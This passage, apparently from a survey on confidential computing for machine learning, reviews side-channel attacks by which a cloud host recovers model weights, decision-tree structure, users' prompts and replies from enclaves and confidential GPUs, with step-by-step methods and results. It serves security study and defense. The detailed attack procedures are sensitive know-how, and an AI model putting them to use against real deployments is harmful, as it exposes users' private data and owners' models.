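Constant-time code does not prevent this attack. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the example of a routine that swaps two numbers if a secret bit is 1. The constant-time version runs the same instructions and writes to both addresses either way, so page faults and instruction counts don't reveal the bit. However, both ciphertexts stay the same if the bit is 0, because the routine writes the old numbers back, and both change if the bit is 1 and the numbers differ. According to *Obelix* (2025), constant-time programs are "particularly vulnerable" to this kind of attack.

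### Turning a trace into a working substitute

Two floating-point results in a neural network rarely match by chance, but activation functions make matches much more common. ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly zero, and sigmoid rounds to 1 for large enough sums.

For the neuron with weights 0.5 and −1.2 and a bias of 0.3, the inputs 1 and 1 give a sum of −0.4, and the inputs 0 and 1 give −0.9. ReLU returns zero for both. If the program overwrites the first result with the second, and nothing else in the same encrypted block changes, the ciphertext stays the same. The host can then guess that both sums were negative.

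Such guesses are too vague to calculate the weights from. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to convert a whole trace into weights for a substitute model. The substitute has different weights and may have a different architecture, but it is meant to do the same task as the original.

1. The attacker collects data of the same general type as the victim's, such as photographs or chest X-rays, and divides them into small tasks. Eight classes of photographs give 28 pairs, and each pair makes a task of telling two classes apart.
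2. The attacker trains an ordinary network for each task, runs it and records which memory writes repeated the previous value.
3. The second network compresses this record into 64 numbers and expands them into a full set of weights for a substitute.
4. The attacker tests the substitute on the task and adjusts the second network to reduce the errors. It repeats this across all the tasks, so that the second network learns how traces relate to tasks in general.
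5. The attacker records a trace from the victim, whose task is new to the second network, and generates a substitute from it.

The last step takes one run of the victim if the task has two classes, and at least one run per class if it has more. The attacker only watches while other people use the model. The attack on weights in SGX, by comparison, needs thousands of runs with inputs the attacker chooses.

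Yuan and colleagues report that the substitutes reached 77% to 97% accuracy, while the original models scored 90% to 98% on the image tasks. Most of the tasks had only two classes, where guessing gives 50%, so a substitute with 77% accuracy has lost a good part of the original's ability. On a task with ten classes, the simplest substitute for a ResNet, a common image network, reached 68% to 73%. The researchers raised this to between 91% and 94% by generating 21 substitutes from the same trace and combining their votes.

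The generated weights also help an attacker who can query the model. To match the victim's accuracy by training only on its answers, the attacker needed at least 80% as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training data. Starting from the generated weights reduced this to about 15%.

Park and colleagues object that the attack works only on AMD's machines, since reading an SGX enclave's ciphertext requires physical access to the hardware. They also point out that the attack recovers what the model does rather than its exact architecture or weights. A company that sells a single medical classifier still loses most of its advantage to a rival with a working substitute, but the owner of a general-purpose model loses much less if an attacker can reproduce only one narrow task.

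The evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. Yuan and colleagues' single-stepping tool for AMD machines did not work with the firmware they needed, so they simulated the traces of complete networks on an ordinary processor. They found that simulated and real traces were identical for the programs they could run both ways, and that the attack still worked when the trace lacked 63 of every 64 writes. For their largest type of model, a vision transformer, they used a working attack tool but generated only the weights of its self-attention layers, assuming the rest of the model was public. The study makes a good case that the trace contains enough information to steal a model, but it doesn't demonstrate the theft of a complete network from a real SEV-SNP machine.

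### Copying every test in a decision tree

The attack on decision trees by Sander and colleagues lets the host recover which input each test uses, the number it compares that input with, and the order of the tests. This structure can reveal something about the training data, such as the range of values along each path, that a substitute tree with the same answers might not.

The attacker can change one input at a time to learn which input a test uses, then find the test's stored number by binary search. Each query also passes through other tests, so the attacker narrows down their stored numbers at the same time.

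The number of queries grows roughly in line with:

d × l + l × log₂(b/ε)

Here d is the number of inputs, l is the number of leaves (the end points of the tree), b is the range of an input and ε is the precision the attacker wants. For a 2016 attack that uses only the model's answers, the formula is l² × d × log₂(b/ε). With 20 inputs, 100 leaves and a precision of one thousandth of the range, the two formulas give about 3,000 and 2 million respectively.

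The measured gap was smaller, because such formulas leave out constant factors. On a tree with 315 nodes that predicts the energy use of appliances, both attacks produced perfect copies. The older attack used 28,088 queries and the new one used 4,090. On a tree with 453 nodes, trained on recordings of brain activity, the older attack's best copy agreed with the original on only 64% of inputs, while the new attack produced a perfect copy with 5,896 queries.

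Owners can make copying harder by combining many trees and returning only the majority vote or the average. That hides the individual trees from someone who sees only the answers, but the trace still shows the branches in each tree. Sander and colleagues expect that a host could reconstruct all the tests from the trace and estimate the missing predictions at the leaves, but they have not tried it.

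The choice of compiler, like the build settings, can determine whether a tree leaks. In optimized builds of the mlpack library, GCC produced no conditional branch at the critical point, but Clang did. An owner who inspected only the source code could not tell these builds apart.

### Finding the zeros with a stopwatch

Recent Intel Xeon processors contain a unit for multiplying tables of numbers, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, found that the unit works faster when the tables contain zeros, probably because it skips some of the work. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 54,000 processor cycles when a table had no zeros, 46,000 when half its entries were zero and 38,700 when all were zero. *FeatureBleed* (2026) confirms that the time depends on the number of zeros.

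Dizani and colleagues used this to find the zeros among 64 hidden weights. The attacker sends the model a random pattern of zeros and other numbers, then the reverse pattern, and times both. The slower pattern probably has more of its non-zero numbers lined up with non-zero weights, so the attacker tallies the slower patterns. Over many rounds, the tally has more non-zero inputs than zeros at positions with non-zero weights, and about the same number of each at positions where the weight is zero.

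After five minutes the attack classified 60% of the weights correctly, little better than chance. After 50 minutes it classified all 64 correctly. An ordinary user of the same server can carry out the attack by sending queries and timing the responses, without controlling the operating system or seeing the model's answers.

The attack reveals only whether a weight is zero, not its value, so it reveals most about models whose owners have deliberately set many weights to zero to save computation. It is also slow. Checking 64 weights took 50 minutes, and at that rate a million would take about 18 months, even if the method worked equally well on a large layer. The researchers tested the attack on a network with a single layer. They argue that SGX would not change the timing, but they describe no test inside an enclave. They could measure the timing difference clearly only when the AMX unit had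 been idle for a while, so a busy server may leak less.

THOR is still relevant to anyone checking machine learning code. A program can follow the same path and use the same addresses whatever the weights are, but its running time can still vary with the weights if the time taken by one instruction does. A check of only branches and memory addresses would not detect this.

### From a few thousand weights to hundreds of billions

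Spielman and colleagues recovered 1,200 weights and biases. The largest decision tree had 469 nodes, and THOR's target had 64 weights. Yuan and colleagues attacked much larger networks, including ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, but did not recover any of the originals. Their simplest substitute for image networks had five layers.

Leading models have "billions to trillions of weights", according to *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on graphics processors. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 language models has 405 billion weights, more than 300 million times as many as Spielman and colleagues recovered. Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers a large language model's weights from an enclave through software side channels.

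*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) has the closest result, though it is a different kind of attack. The paper examines designs that leave most of the arithmetic to a graphics processor outside the enclave. In one such design, the graphics processor holds some of the weights in shuffled order and the enclave keeps the shuffling key. The enclave adds noise to the numbers it sends out so that the host can't work out the key from them.

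Calculating the effect of new noise each time would be too slow, so the enclave mixes its noise from a small, fixed set of patterns that it prepared in advance. An attacker who collects enough messages can identify what the noise has in common and separate it from the data. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and they show that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

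This success does not carry over to models that run entirely inside an enclave. Saini and colleagues assume an enclave with no side channels and exploit a flaw in the protocol around it. Their attacker already has the shuffled weights and lacks only the key. A host that attacks a fully enclosed model has to extract all the weights through a side channel.

It may not need all of them, however. Many companies take a public model and adapt it to their own purposes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes as the standard way to customize large language models. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables of numbers:

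W′ = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a typical inner width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The weights in B and A, called an adapter, are the only part the company has to keep secret. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has the public model needs to extract only the adapter.

If each weight took a binary search of 20 steps, as in the attack on SGX, recovering the full table would take 336 million runs, while recovering the adapter would take 1.3 million. The public weights would also help the attacker, who could use them to calculate the exact inputs to the first adapted layer for any prompt.

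Researchers have already copied adapters by other means. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies the adapters of image models by querying the models and training on their answers. *VeilTune* (2026) targets three protocols that let a model's owner and a data owner fine-tune a model together without showing each other their secrets. The data owner can build a copy of the adapter from the intermediate results that these protocols reveal.

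Neither study uses a side channel in an enclave, and the attack on SGX would need substantial changes to work on an adapter. LoRA has no activation function between A and B, so the host has no exponential there whose instructions it could count. The host would have to look for the adapter's influence later in the computation, after the model has added it to the much larger contribution of the public weights. It would also have to use prompts made of ordinary tokens.

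## Can the host read users' prompts and the model's replies?

A malicious host can recover most of a user's prompt from an Intel TDX machine, and can also recover the model's reply if the server uses a particular speed optimization. In both cases, the host watches which parts of memory the program uses, because these depend on the text. Researchers have shown both attacks on language models with one to about eight billion weights.

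Hornetz and colleagues watched the tokenizer. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, watched the network itself.

### How a tokenizer's lookups give away words

A tokenizer looks up each piece of text in the model's vocabulary to find its number. Meta's Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and checking them one by one would be slow, so most programs use a hash table. A hash function turns the piece of text into the number of a bucket, which is a short list of tokens. The program reads through that list until it finds the piece or reaches the end.

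In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the word "Hello" is the second entry in bucket 2,813, after "PAINT". To look up "Hello", the program reads "PAINT", which doesn't match, then reads "Hello" and stops. Each entry stays in the same place in memory while the program runs, so a host that knows where the entries are can tell that the lookup ended at "Hello", even though it can't read the entry.

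The host first blocks the pages that hold the vocabulary and records which ones the program tries to access, as in other controlled-channel attacks. It blocks each page again once the program has moved to another page. Llama 3.2's vocabulary takes up 2,175 pages, with about 59 tokens per page, so the page number alone leaves too many candidate tokens.

Before blocking a page again, the host uses the cache to check which of the page's 64 lines the enclave has just used. Trying to read a line doesn't reveal its contents, but takes longer if the enclave has a copy of that line in the cache. The host can time the read, or put it inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. The processor cancels the transaction if the enclave's copy is in the cache of the same core. In a trial on an old encryption routine, this method identified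 part of the key in all 1,000 attempts.

The host has to check the cache quickly because other data may soon push the line out. It therefore also blocks a page that the program always uses just after a lookup. The fault on this page triggers the check and marks where one lookup ends and the next begins.

Neighbouring entries can still share a cache line. The entry after "Hello" on its page is "fection", a fragment of words such as "infection", and the host may be unable to tell which of the two the program read. But the lookup started with "PAINT", which is in bucket 2,813, and "fection" is in bucket 1,712, so the program must have read "Hello". If a lookup touches only one page, the host can't rule out entries this way, so it picks the candidate that comes first on the page. Hornetz and colleagues found that this guess is usually right.

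The tokenizer also looks up many pieces of text that do not end up in the result. Llama.cpp, the attacked program, uses byte-pair encoding, which joins short pieces into longer ones that are in the vocabulary. To tokenize a prompt that begins "Please reverse", it tries pieces such as "leas" and "lease re". When a piece is not in the vocabulary, the search runs to the end of a bucket, and the host wrongly records the last entry there. But the program finally looks up the tokens it has chosen, one after another and in order, so the host's record contains the whole prompt, surrounded by fragments.

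### Five hundred questions, each observed once

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, using the one-billion-weight version of each. They sent 500 questions from a public dataset to llama.cpp in a TDX virtual machine, and the host recorded the processing of each question once. A language model, GPT-5 nano, then picked the prompt out of the fragments. The researchers compared the result with the original character by character:

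similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

If the host reads "Rosewood Ave." as "Rosewood Ave/", one of 13 characters is wrong and the similarity is 92%.

In a second test, they sent 500 fictitious customer profiles with names, addresses, US Social Security numbers and credit card details. They counted an item as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the host's raw record, and did not use a language model to clean up the record.

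| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The questions that the host did not recover perfectly were mostly still readable. For Llama 3.2, the averages imply a similarity of about 80% for these 213 questions. The profiles are a more convincing test because GPT-5 nano could have used general knowledge to repair a damaged question from a public dataset, whereas the card numbers came directly from the record. Long items such as addresses failed more often than short ones because a single wrong token counted as a failure.

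Users would be unlikely to notice the attack, because tokenizing a question while the host watched took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3.

The preparation takes longer. The host can work out each entry's position within its page by studying the program, but the virtual machine's operating system scatters the pages across memory. Once the host finds one token on a page, it can locate all the others there, so it needs to find 2,175 tokens. For each one, it sends three prompts: the token repeated about ten times, the same token repeated twice as many times, and a different token. The right page is one that the program uses about twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third.

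Building the map took about ten seconds per page, or six hours in total, and it stays valid until the program restarts. Many of the prompts can each cover two tokens, so the attacker needs about 4,000 prompts. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that testing 50 tokens at a time would reduce the number to about 120.

The tests don't fully show how well the attack would work on a commercial service. The researchers tested the preparation only on Llama 3.2, where it was almost perfectly accurate, and measured how well prompts could be recovered with the map already known. Their virtual machine also had only one processor core. A server that tokenizes several users' prompts at once would mix their activity in the record, and the host would have to separate it.

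### Replies and the embedding table

The model produces its reply as a series of token numbers, which the program has to turn back into text. It can use each number as a position in a long list, so it doesn't need a hash table. In llama.cpp, each entry in that list is 40 bytes. A 64-byte cache line can't hold two whole entries, and only one entry can lie across any boundary between lines. If the program reads the whole entry, the lines it touches therefore identify the token exactly.

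Hornetz and colleagues expect that a host could recover replies this way, but did not test this. Jo and colleagues list replies among the things their attack recovers, a claim that goes beyond what their experiments showed.

The network also looks up each token number in its embedding table, where each row is a list of numbers representing one token, so the address it reads depends on the token. In a model that uses 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, a row takes up 8 KiB, or two pages, so a host could in principle identify the token from page faults alone. This would work for replies as well as prompts, since a language model takes in each token it has produced to produce the next.

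According to Jo and colleagues, *I Know What You Said* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the embedding table to recover both prompts and replies. The attacker was an ordinary program that watched the cache of a computer it shared with the model, so the study doesn't demonstrate an attack on an enclave. But an enclave's host controls the machine and can usually observe more than an ordinary program can. Jo and colleagues assume that a careful developer has closed this leak, for example by computing the numbers for each token instead of looking them up.

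### Why skipping inactive neurons leaks the text

A language model normally uses all the weights in a layer for every token, so the memory addresses it reads for those weights do not depend on the text. Some servers use faster methods that lack this property.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which is a large group of neurons followed by a step called the down projection. This step multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's outgoing weights and adds up the results:

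result = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here a₁ is the output of the first neuron and d₁ is the list of its outgoing weights. If relu has set a₁ to zero, the first term is zero, so the program can skip it without reading d₁. Neurons are often inactive in this way, which researchers call activation sparsity. In the three models with relu or a variant of it that Jo and colleagues studied, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens. Earlier researchers found that skipping inactive neurons reduced the computation in one of these models, OPT-6.7b, by 32%.

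Whether the program reads d₁ now depends on the text. In most of the models Jo and colleagues tested, a neuron's outgoing weights take up 8 KiB, or roughly two pages, so the host can tell from page faults whether a neuron is active without having to examine the cache.

To find the right pages, the host watches the virtual machine load the model. The attacker has a copy of the model file and knows which disk blocks contain each neuron's weights. Since the host runs the disk, it can see when the virtual machine requests those blocks, and it uses page faults to track where they are placed in memory. Encrypting the disk would not prevent this on its own, because the blocks would stay in the same order. The owner would also have to shuffle the weights within the file.

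Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the models by 33% to 114%, which a user or administrator might notice. Jo and colleagues instead chose up to 100 neurons that together best distinguish tokens, starting with the most informative one and repeatedly adding the one that contributed the most new information. Watching only these slowed the models by 3.7% to 7.2%. They measured this on one type of prompt, an airline review, with 30-token replies.

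In theory, the host could identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000 by watching just 15 neurons, because 15 neurons that are each either active or inactive can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns. Each neuron would have to give one full bit of information, which means being active for half of all tokens, independently of the others. A neuron that is active for only 1.5% of tokens gives about 0.11 bits, because it is nearly always inactive. The host therefore has to watch more neurons in very sparse models.

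### From 100 yes-or-no answers to a sentence

The attacker reconstructs the text one token at a time, using its own copy of the model. Suppose it has recovered "The patient has" and the host is watching just four neurons. For the next token, the first and third neurons were active, which can be written as 1010.

1. The attacker runs its copy of the model on "The patient has" and ranks all tokens by how likely they are to come next. The list might begin with "a", "been" and "diabetes".
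2. It calculates which of the four neurons each candidate would activate, starting with the most likely. If "a" gives 0110 and "been" gives 1000, it rejects both.
3. It accepts the first candidate that matches. If "diabetes" gives 1010, the text becomes "The patient has diabetes", and the attacker moves on to the next token.

The ranking helps because several tokens can produce the same pattern, and the most likely of them is usually correct. It also saves time, because the attacker often finds a match among the first few candidates. A mistake rarely causes errors in the rest of the text, since the activity of first-layer neurons depends mostly on the current token.

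Jo and colleagues tested five models with seven to eight billion weights on airline reviews, medical questions, court cases and two collections of synthetic prompts. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores how many short token sequences two texts share, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 neurons, the score was above 0.95 for every model and dataset, for prompts and replies together. Four of the models came close to this with 30 neurons, while OPT-6.7b, the sparsest, needed at least 80.

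The remaining errors can be misleading. When the host watched only 40 neurons in OPT-6.7b, it recovered the date "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". The method tries likely words first, so its mistakes tend to look plausible, and a wrong year is harder to spot than a slash in place of a full stop.

The attack also works if the owner has fine-tuned the model and kept the changes secret. Jo and colleagues added private LoRA adapters to the models, while the attacker still used the public versions. The attack still scored at least 0.98 on four models when the host watched 200 neurons, and 0.91 on OPT-6.7b with 400. The adapters were small, were trained to write personalized news headlines, and changed only the attention layers. More extensive fine-tuning could change the neurons' activity more.

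The attack is less reliable if the host can't see all the neurons. Some servers keep the most active neurons on a graphics processor and leave the rest to the main processor. Jo and colleagues examined a case in which the host saw only the less active half. The attack still scored perfectly on three models with 50 neurons, and it scored 0.90 on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B with 400. On OPT-6.7b it scored 0.03, even with 400 neurons, because that model's most informative neurons were among the most active and the host couldn't see them.

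The main limit on this attack is that it requires a server that skips inactive neurons. The researchers used PowerInfer, which is based on llama.cpp and designed to do this. Two of their five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, don't use ReLU, and few of their neurons output exactly zero. For these, the researchers modified PowerInfer to discard the smaller half of each layer's outputs. An owner can stop the attack by turning off the optimization, but the model will run more slowly.

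### A known vocabulary or a copy of the weights

To read the tokenizer's lookups, the host has to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the vocabulary is usually easy to get, because companies often build private models by fine-tuning public ones and keep the same vocabulary. They did not consider an owner who creates a new vocabulary and keeps it secret. The host also has to send its own prompts to the running program to find the vocabulary's entries in memory.

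To watch the neurons, an attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights but doesn't need to send the model anything. Suppose a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, installs a public model and lets only its own staff use it. The cloud provider can't send prompts, so it couldn't prepare the attack on the tokenizer the way Hornetz and colleagues did. But it could still download the same public model and, if the hospital's server skips inactive neurons, watch which ones are active.

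If a company has trained its own model and sells access to it, the host can become a customer and locate the vocabulary, but it has no copy of the weights. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can send prompts could manage without the weights by recording which neurons known text activates and comparing later recordings with these, but they have not tested this.

### Recovering images and locations from ciphertexts

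On AMD machines that let the host read ciphertexts, users' data can leak even if the program always reads the same addresses. In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this ciphertext side channel to recover images that users had sent to a neural network. The attacker must send the network images of the same general type and record the ciphertexts, but doesn't need to know its weights or architecture.

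Some details of the image never reach the host, so the attacker has to fill them in. A neural network trained on the attacker's own images first turns the ciphertext record into a blurred picture, h. The attacker then looks for the image x that makes this product as large as possible:

p(h | x) × p(x)

The first factor is the probability that x would produce the blurred picture, and the second is the probability that x is a realistic image of its kind. An image generator supplies realistic candidates, and the attacker adjusts them until they fit the blurred picture.

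In one test, the attacker had only healthy chest X-rays and tried to recover X-rays of patients with any of 14 diseases. The victim network gave 78% of the recovered images the same diagnosis as the originals when it ran as a compiled program, and 69% when it ran in PyTorch. In another test, the researchers compared each recovered face with 100 photographs, including the original. The original was the closest match in 87% of cases for the compiled program and 70% for PyTorch.

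These figures probably overstate what a host could do in practice. The researchers simulated the detailed recordings, as they had in *HyperTheft*. With a coarser tool and a different network, the original face was the closest match in only about half of cases. The generator also invents some of the detail, so a recovered X-ray can look convincing but be wrong in places. The researchers also recovered videos, with less success, but did not test text.

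*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a host can compare values at different addresses on AMD machines, which address-dependent encryption normally prevents. An AMD command moves an enclave's page to another physical location, where the processor encrypts it again. The host can move many pages to the same location in turn and find the most common ciphertext at each position, which usually stands for zeros. It can then move any other page there and see which parts are zero.

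Yan and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama 2 that uses ReLU. Each encrypted block holds four neurons' outputs, so the host learns only whether at least one of the four is active. For one layer with 13,824 neurons, the host gets 3,456 yes-or-no answers per token.

The researchers used these answers to estimate the location of a place named in a prompt. They trained a simple statistical model on about 31,700 prompts, each asking for the coordinates of a different place. On 7,917 new places, its predictions accounted for 80% of the variation in the true coordinates, compared with the 90% that earlier researchers reached with full access to a model's internal values. The predictions were usually good enough to identify the continent.

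This result is much weaker than recovering a prompt. Yan and colleagues simulated the host's view of the neurons, and the attacker already knew the question's wording and that it ended with a place name. But the result shows that a host can learn something about a prompt's subject without identifying any of its words.

### Why prompts are easier to recover than weights

Researchers have recovered whole prompts to language models but only small numbers of weights, and Yuan and colleagues describe recovering a network's weights as "still hardly achievable". None of these studies tests why, but prompts and weights differ in ways that suggest several reasons.

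First, a prompt is much smaller than a model. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, and a 50-token prompt contains at most 850 bits. A model with one billion 16-bit weights contains up to 16 billion bits. A leak too slow to reveal more than a tiny fraction of the model could therefore still reveal an entire prompt.

Text also affects memory accesses more directly than weights do. The addresses that the program reads in the tokenizer and the embedding table depend on the text. The program normally just multiplies a weight by another number, and it reads the weight from the same address whatever its value. The host can learn about the weight only from a later effect, such as a change in the path through an activation function, which also depends on many other weights.

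An attacker also knows much more in advance about text than about secret weights. Each token comes from a fixed list, and a language model can predict which ones are likely to follow. Images have similar regularities, which is why a generator can fill in missing details. Nobody has a comparable list of likely values for a secret weight. The attacker can also practise on its own prompts, for which it knows the right answer, but not on the victim's secret weights.

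Weights are harder to protect than prompts in one respect, because they stay the same. A host can run a model thousands of times and combine the results, as Spielman and colleagues did with 24,000 runs to recover 1,200 parameters. A user may send a prompt only once, which gives the host one chance to record it, but Hornetz and colleagues showed that a single recording is often enough.

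## Does running the model on a GPU remove the leaks?

Running a model on a graphics processor (GPU) in Nvidia's confidential mode hides most of the arithmetic from the host, but not the work that stays on the main processor (CPU), such as tokenization. The host can also observe some of the traffic between the two processors, and another user of the same GPU may be able to tell which model is running and how long its replies are.

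Most GPUs have no confidential mode. Researchers have proposed using them anyway, by giving the GPU only part of the model or a disguised copy of the weights, but others have since broken many of these schemes.

### How confidential mode works

A GPU needs readable weights in its own memory, and they reach it over the PCIe bus, which the host can monitor. Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU introduced a confidential mode, which works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) is the company's own description. Much of the system is undocumented, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

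1. The host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU erases its memory and sets up a firewall that blocks the host from that memory and from most of the GPU's control registers.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts and loads Nvidia's driver. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
3. A program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key that traces back to a secret burned into the chip. The program checks Nvidia's certificates and compares the GPU's firmware measurements with the values Nvidia publishes.
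4. To send weights or tokens, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its protected memory.
5. The GPU runs the model on readable data, then encrypts the results and returns them through the staging buffer.

The encryption on the bus mixes in a number that changes with every message, so the same data produce a different ciphertext each time. The ciphertext side channel on AMD's processors therefore has no equivalent there. The GPU's own memory isn't encrypted, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, so only the firewall keeps the host out of it.

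Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading about four million positions in the H100's control registers from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02% (1,042 positions) did. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 positions contain.

### What the host can still see on the bus

Nvidia's threat model covers software attacks, basic physical attacks such as tapping the bus, and the replay of old messages. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nertney's section on "side-channel attacks" covers the server's remote management controller and a debugging port, which are both maintenance routes into the GPU. Confidential mode restricts the controller and disables the port. These routes have little to do with the page faults, caches and instruction counts that researchers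 have used against enclaves on CPUs.

The white paper discusses performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. The H100 disables them in full confidential mode. A developer mode, CC-DevTools, encrypts the data the same way but leaves the counters available, so an owner should not use it for a real deployment.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues found six routes that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined what each exposes to the host.

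| Traffic | What the host can still see |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue positions and the number of parts in each command, but not its contents |
| The driver's data transfers to and from the control processor | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | That a new fault has occurred |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | The queue and completion signals of one setup channel |
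| Erasure of freed memory | The commands themselves, which are signed but not encrypted, and the completion signals |
| The model's data and the functions that process them | Unknown, because Nvidia's software for this is closed-source |

The timing leak reveals only the rough size of a transfer. In 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The command queue reveals more, since the number of parts in a command can identify its type with high accuracy. The host can also reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue positions. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

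Gu, Valdez and colleagues did not try to recover a prompt or any weights from this information, and most of it concerns housekeeping rather than the model. The last row of the table matters most to a model's owner. The researchers saw Nvidia's software fetch encryption keys for this traffic and infer that it encrypts both the data and the commands, though they could not confirm this for every part. Encryption doesn't hide when a message passes through the staging buffer, or how long the message is unless the software pads it.

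### What stays on the CPU

Moving the network to a GPU would not stop Hornetz and colleagues' attack on prompts, because the tokenizer usually stays on the CPU. The program also turns the reply's token numbers back into text on the CPU.

Servers that split the network between the GPU and the CPU also leave some neurons on the CPU. For four of the five models Jo and colleagues tested, those neurons were enough to recover the text.

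The CPU also controls the GPU by launching a long series of small GPU programs, called kernels, each of which carries out one step such as a matrix multiplication. A host that tracks the virtual machine's memory pages might detect each time the CPU enters the code that launches a kernel, even if the command is encrypted. None of these studies tested this, but one showed how much a record of kernel launches can reveal.

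### Spying on another partition of the same GPU

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions so several customers can share it. Each partition has its own computing units and its own share of the memory and of the L2 cache, the GPU's largest cache. Nvidia also intends MIG to let a confidential virtual machine use one partition instead of a whole GPU.

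*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents an attack that crosses these partitions. It relies on memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts new ones. Launching a kernel triggers these barriers, and on the H100 they slightly delay memory operations in every partition. The attacker repeatedly times one kind of read in its own partition. These reads take about 0.7% longer while another partition is launching kernels.

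That is enough because language models launch so many kernels. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000. Each model has its own sequence of steps, some longer than others, so its launches form a recognizable pattern. The researchers recorded 300 three-second traces from each of 20 language models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94%.

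The attacker can also work out the length of a reply. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, with long kernels and few launches. It then produces the reply one token at a time, with many short kernels. The length of this second phase gave the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of GPT-Neo's replies, which ranged from 30 to 100 tokens. The first phase can reveal the length of the prompt, but this was very difficult with Llama 3.2 1B because the phase was so short. The lengths of the prompt and reply together hint at the task. For example, a long prompt with a short reply may be a request for a summary.

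Gu, Levine and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack in confidential mode, because Nvidia had not yet released the driver that combines confidential mode with MIG. The attack would probably still work, because the delay comes from the hardware and encrypting the bus does not affect it. The researchers first noticed the barriers through performance counters, then switched to timing because secure environments disable the counters.

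The attack has other limits. The length measurements assume that the model handles one request at a time. If it handles several together, the attacker sees a set of reply lengths but can't match them to prompts. Other customers' kernels add noise, and on the older A100, kernel launches don't trigger the barriers. An owner can avoid the problem by renting the whole GPU. On a shared GPU, the host decides who gets the neighbouring partitions and could take one itself.

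Nvidia's partitions leak in other ways too. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that measures delays when the hardware moves memory pages between the CPU and the GPU, and uses them to estimate how many tokens a language model has processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Separate GPUs can also leak if they share a connection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang (2025) used delays and performance counters on NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, to identify which of 18 applications was running. Disabling the counters would not remove the leak through delays.

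### Does a GPU do the same work for every input?

GPUs arguably leak little else. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 table takes about 16.8 million multiplications, whatever the numbers are, and the program reads every weight in the same order each time. It doesn't look anything up by content, as a tokenizer does, or choose a path, as a decision tree does.

This argument is strongest for the weights. Spielman and colleagues' attack needed an exact instruction count for each neuron, and none of the GPU studies describes a way for the host to get one. A GPU also runs its threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, so even a precise timing would usually cover the work of many neurons.

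For prompts and replies, the work is the same for each token but not for each request, which is why an attacker can learn their lengths. Skipping inactive neurons also makes the work depend on the text, and so do two other common ways of speeding up language models:

- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of weights, and the choice depends on the token.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The number it accepts depends on how predictable the text is.

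According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, nobody has systematically studied side channels from speculative decoding in enclaves. The same is true of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, and of the cache where it stores earlier results. The lack of published attacks on these parts is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe.

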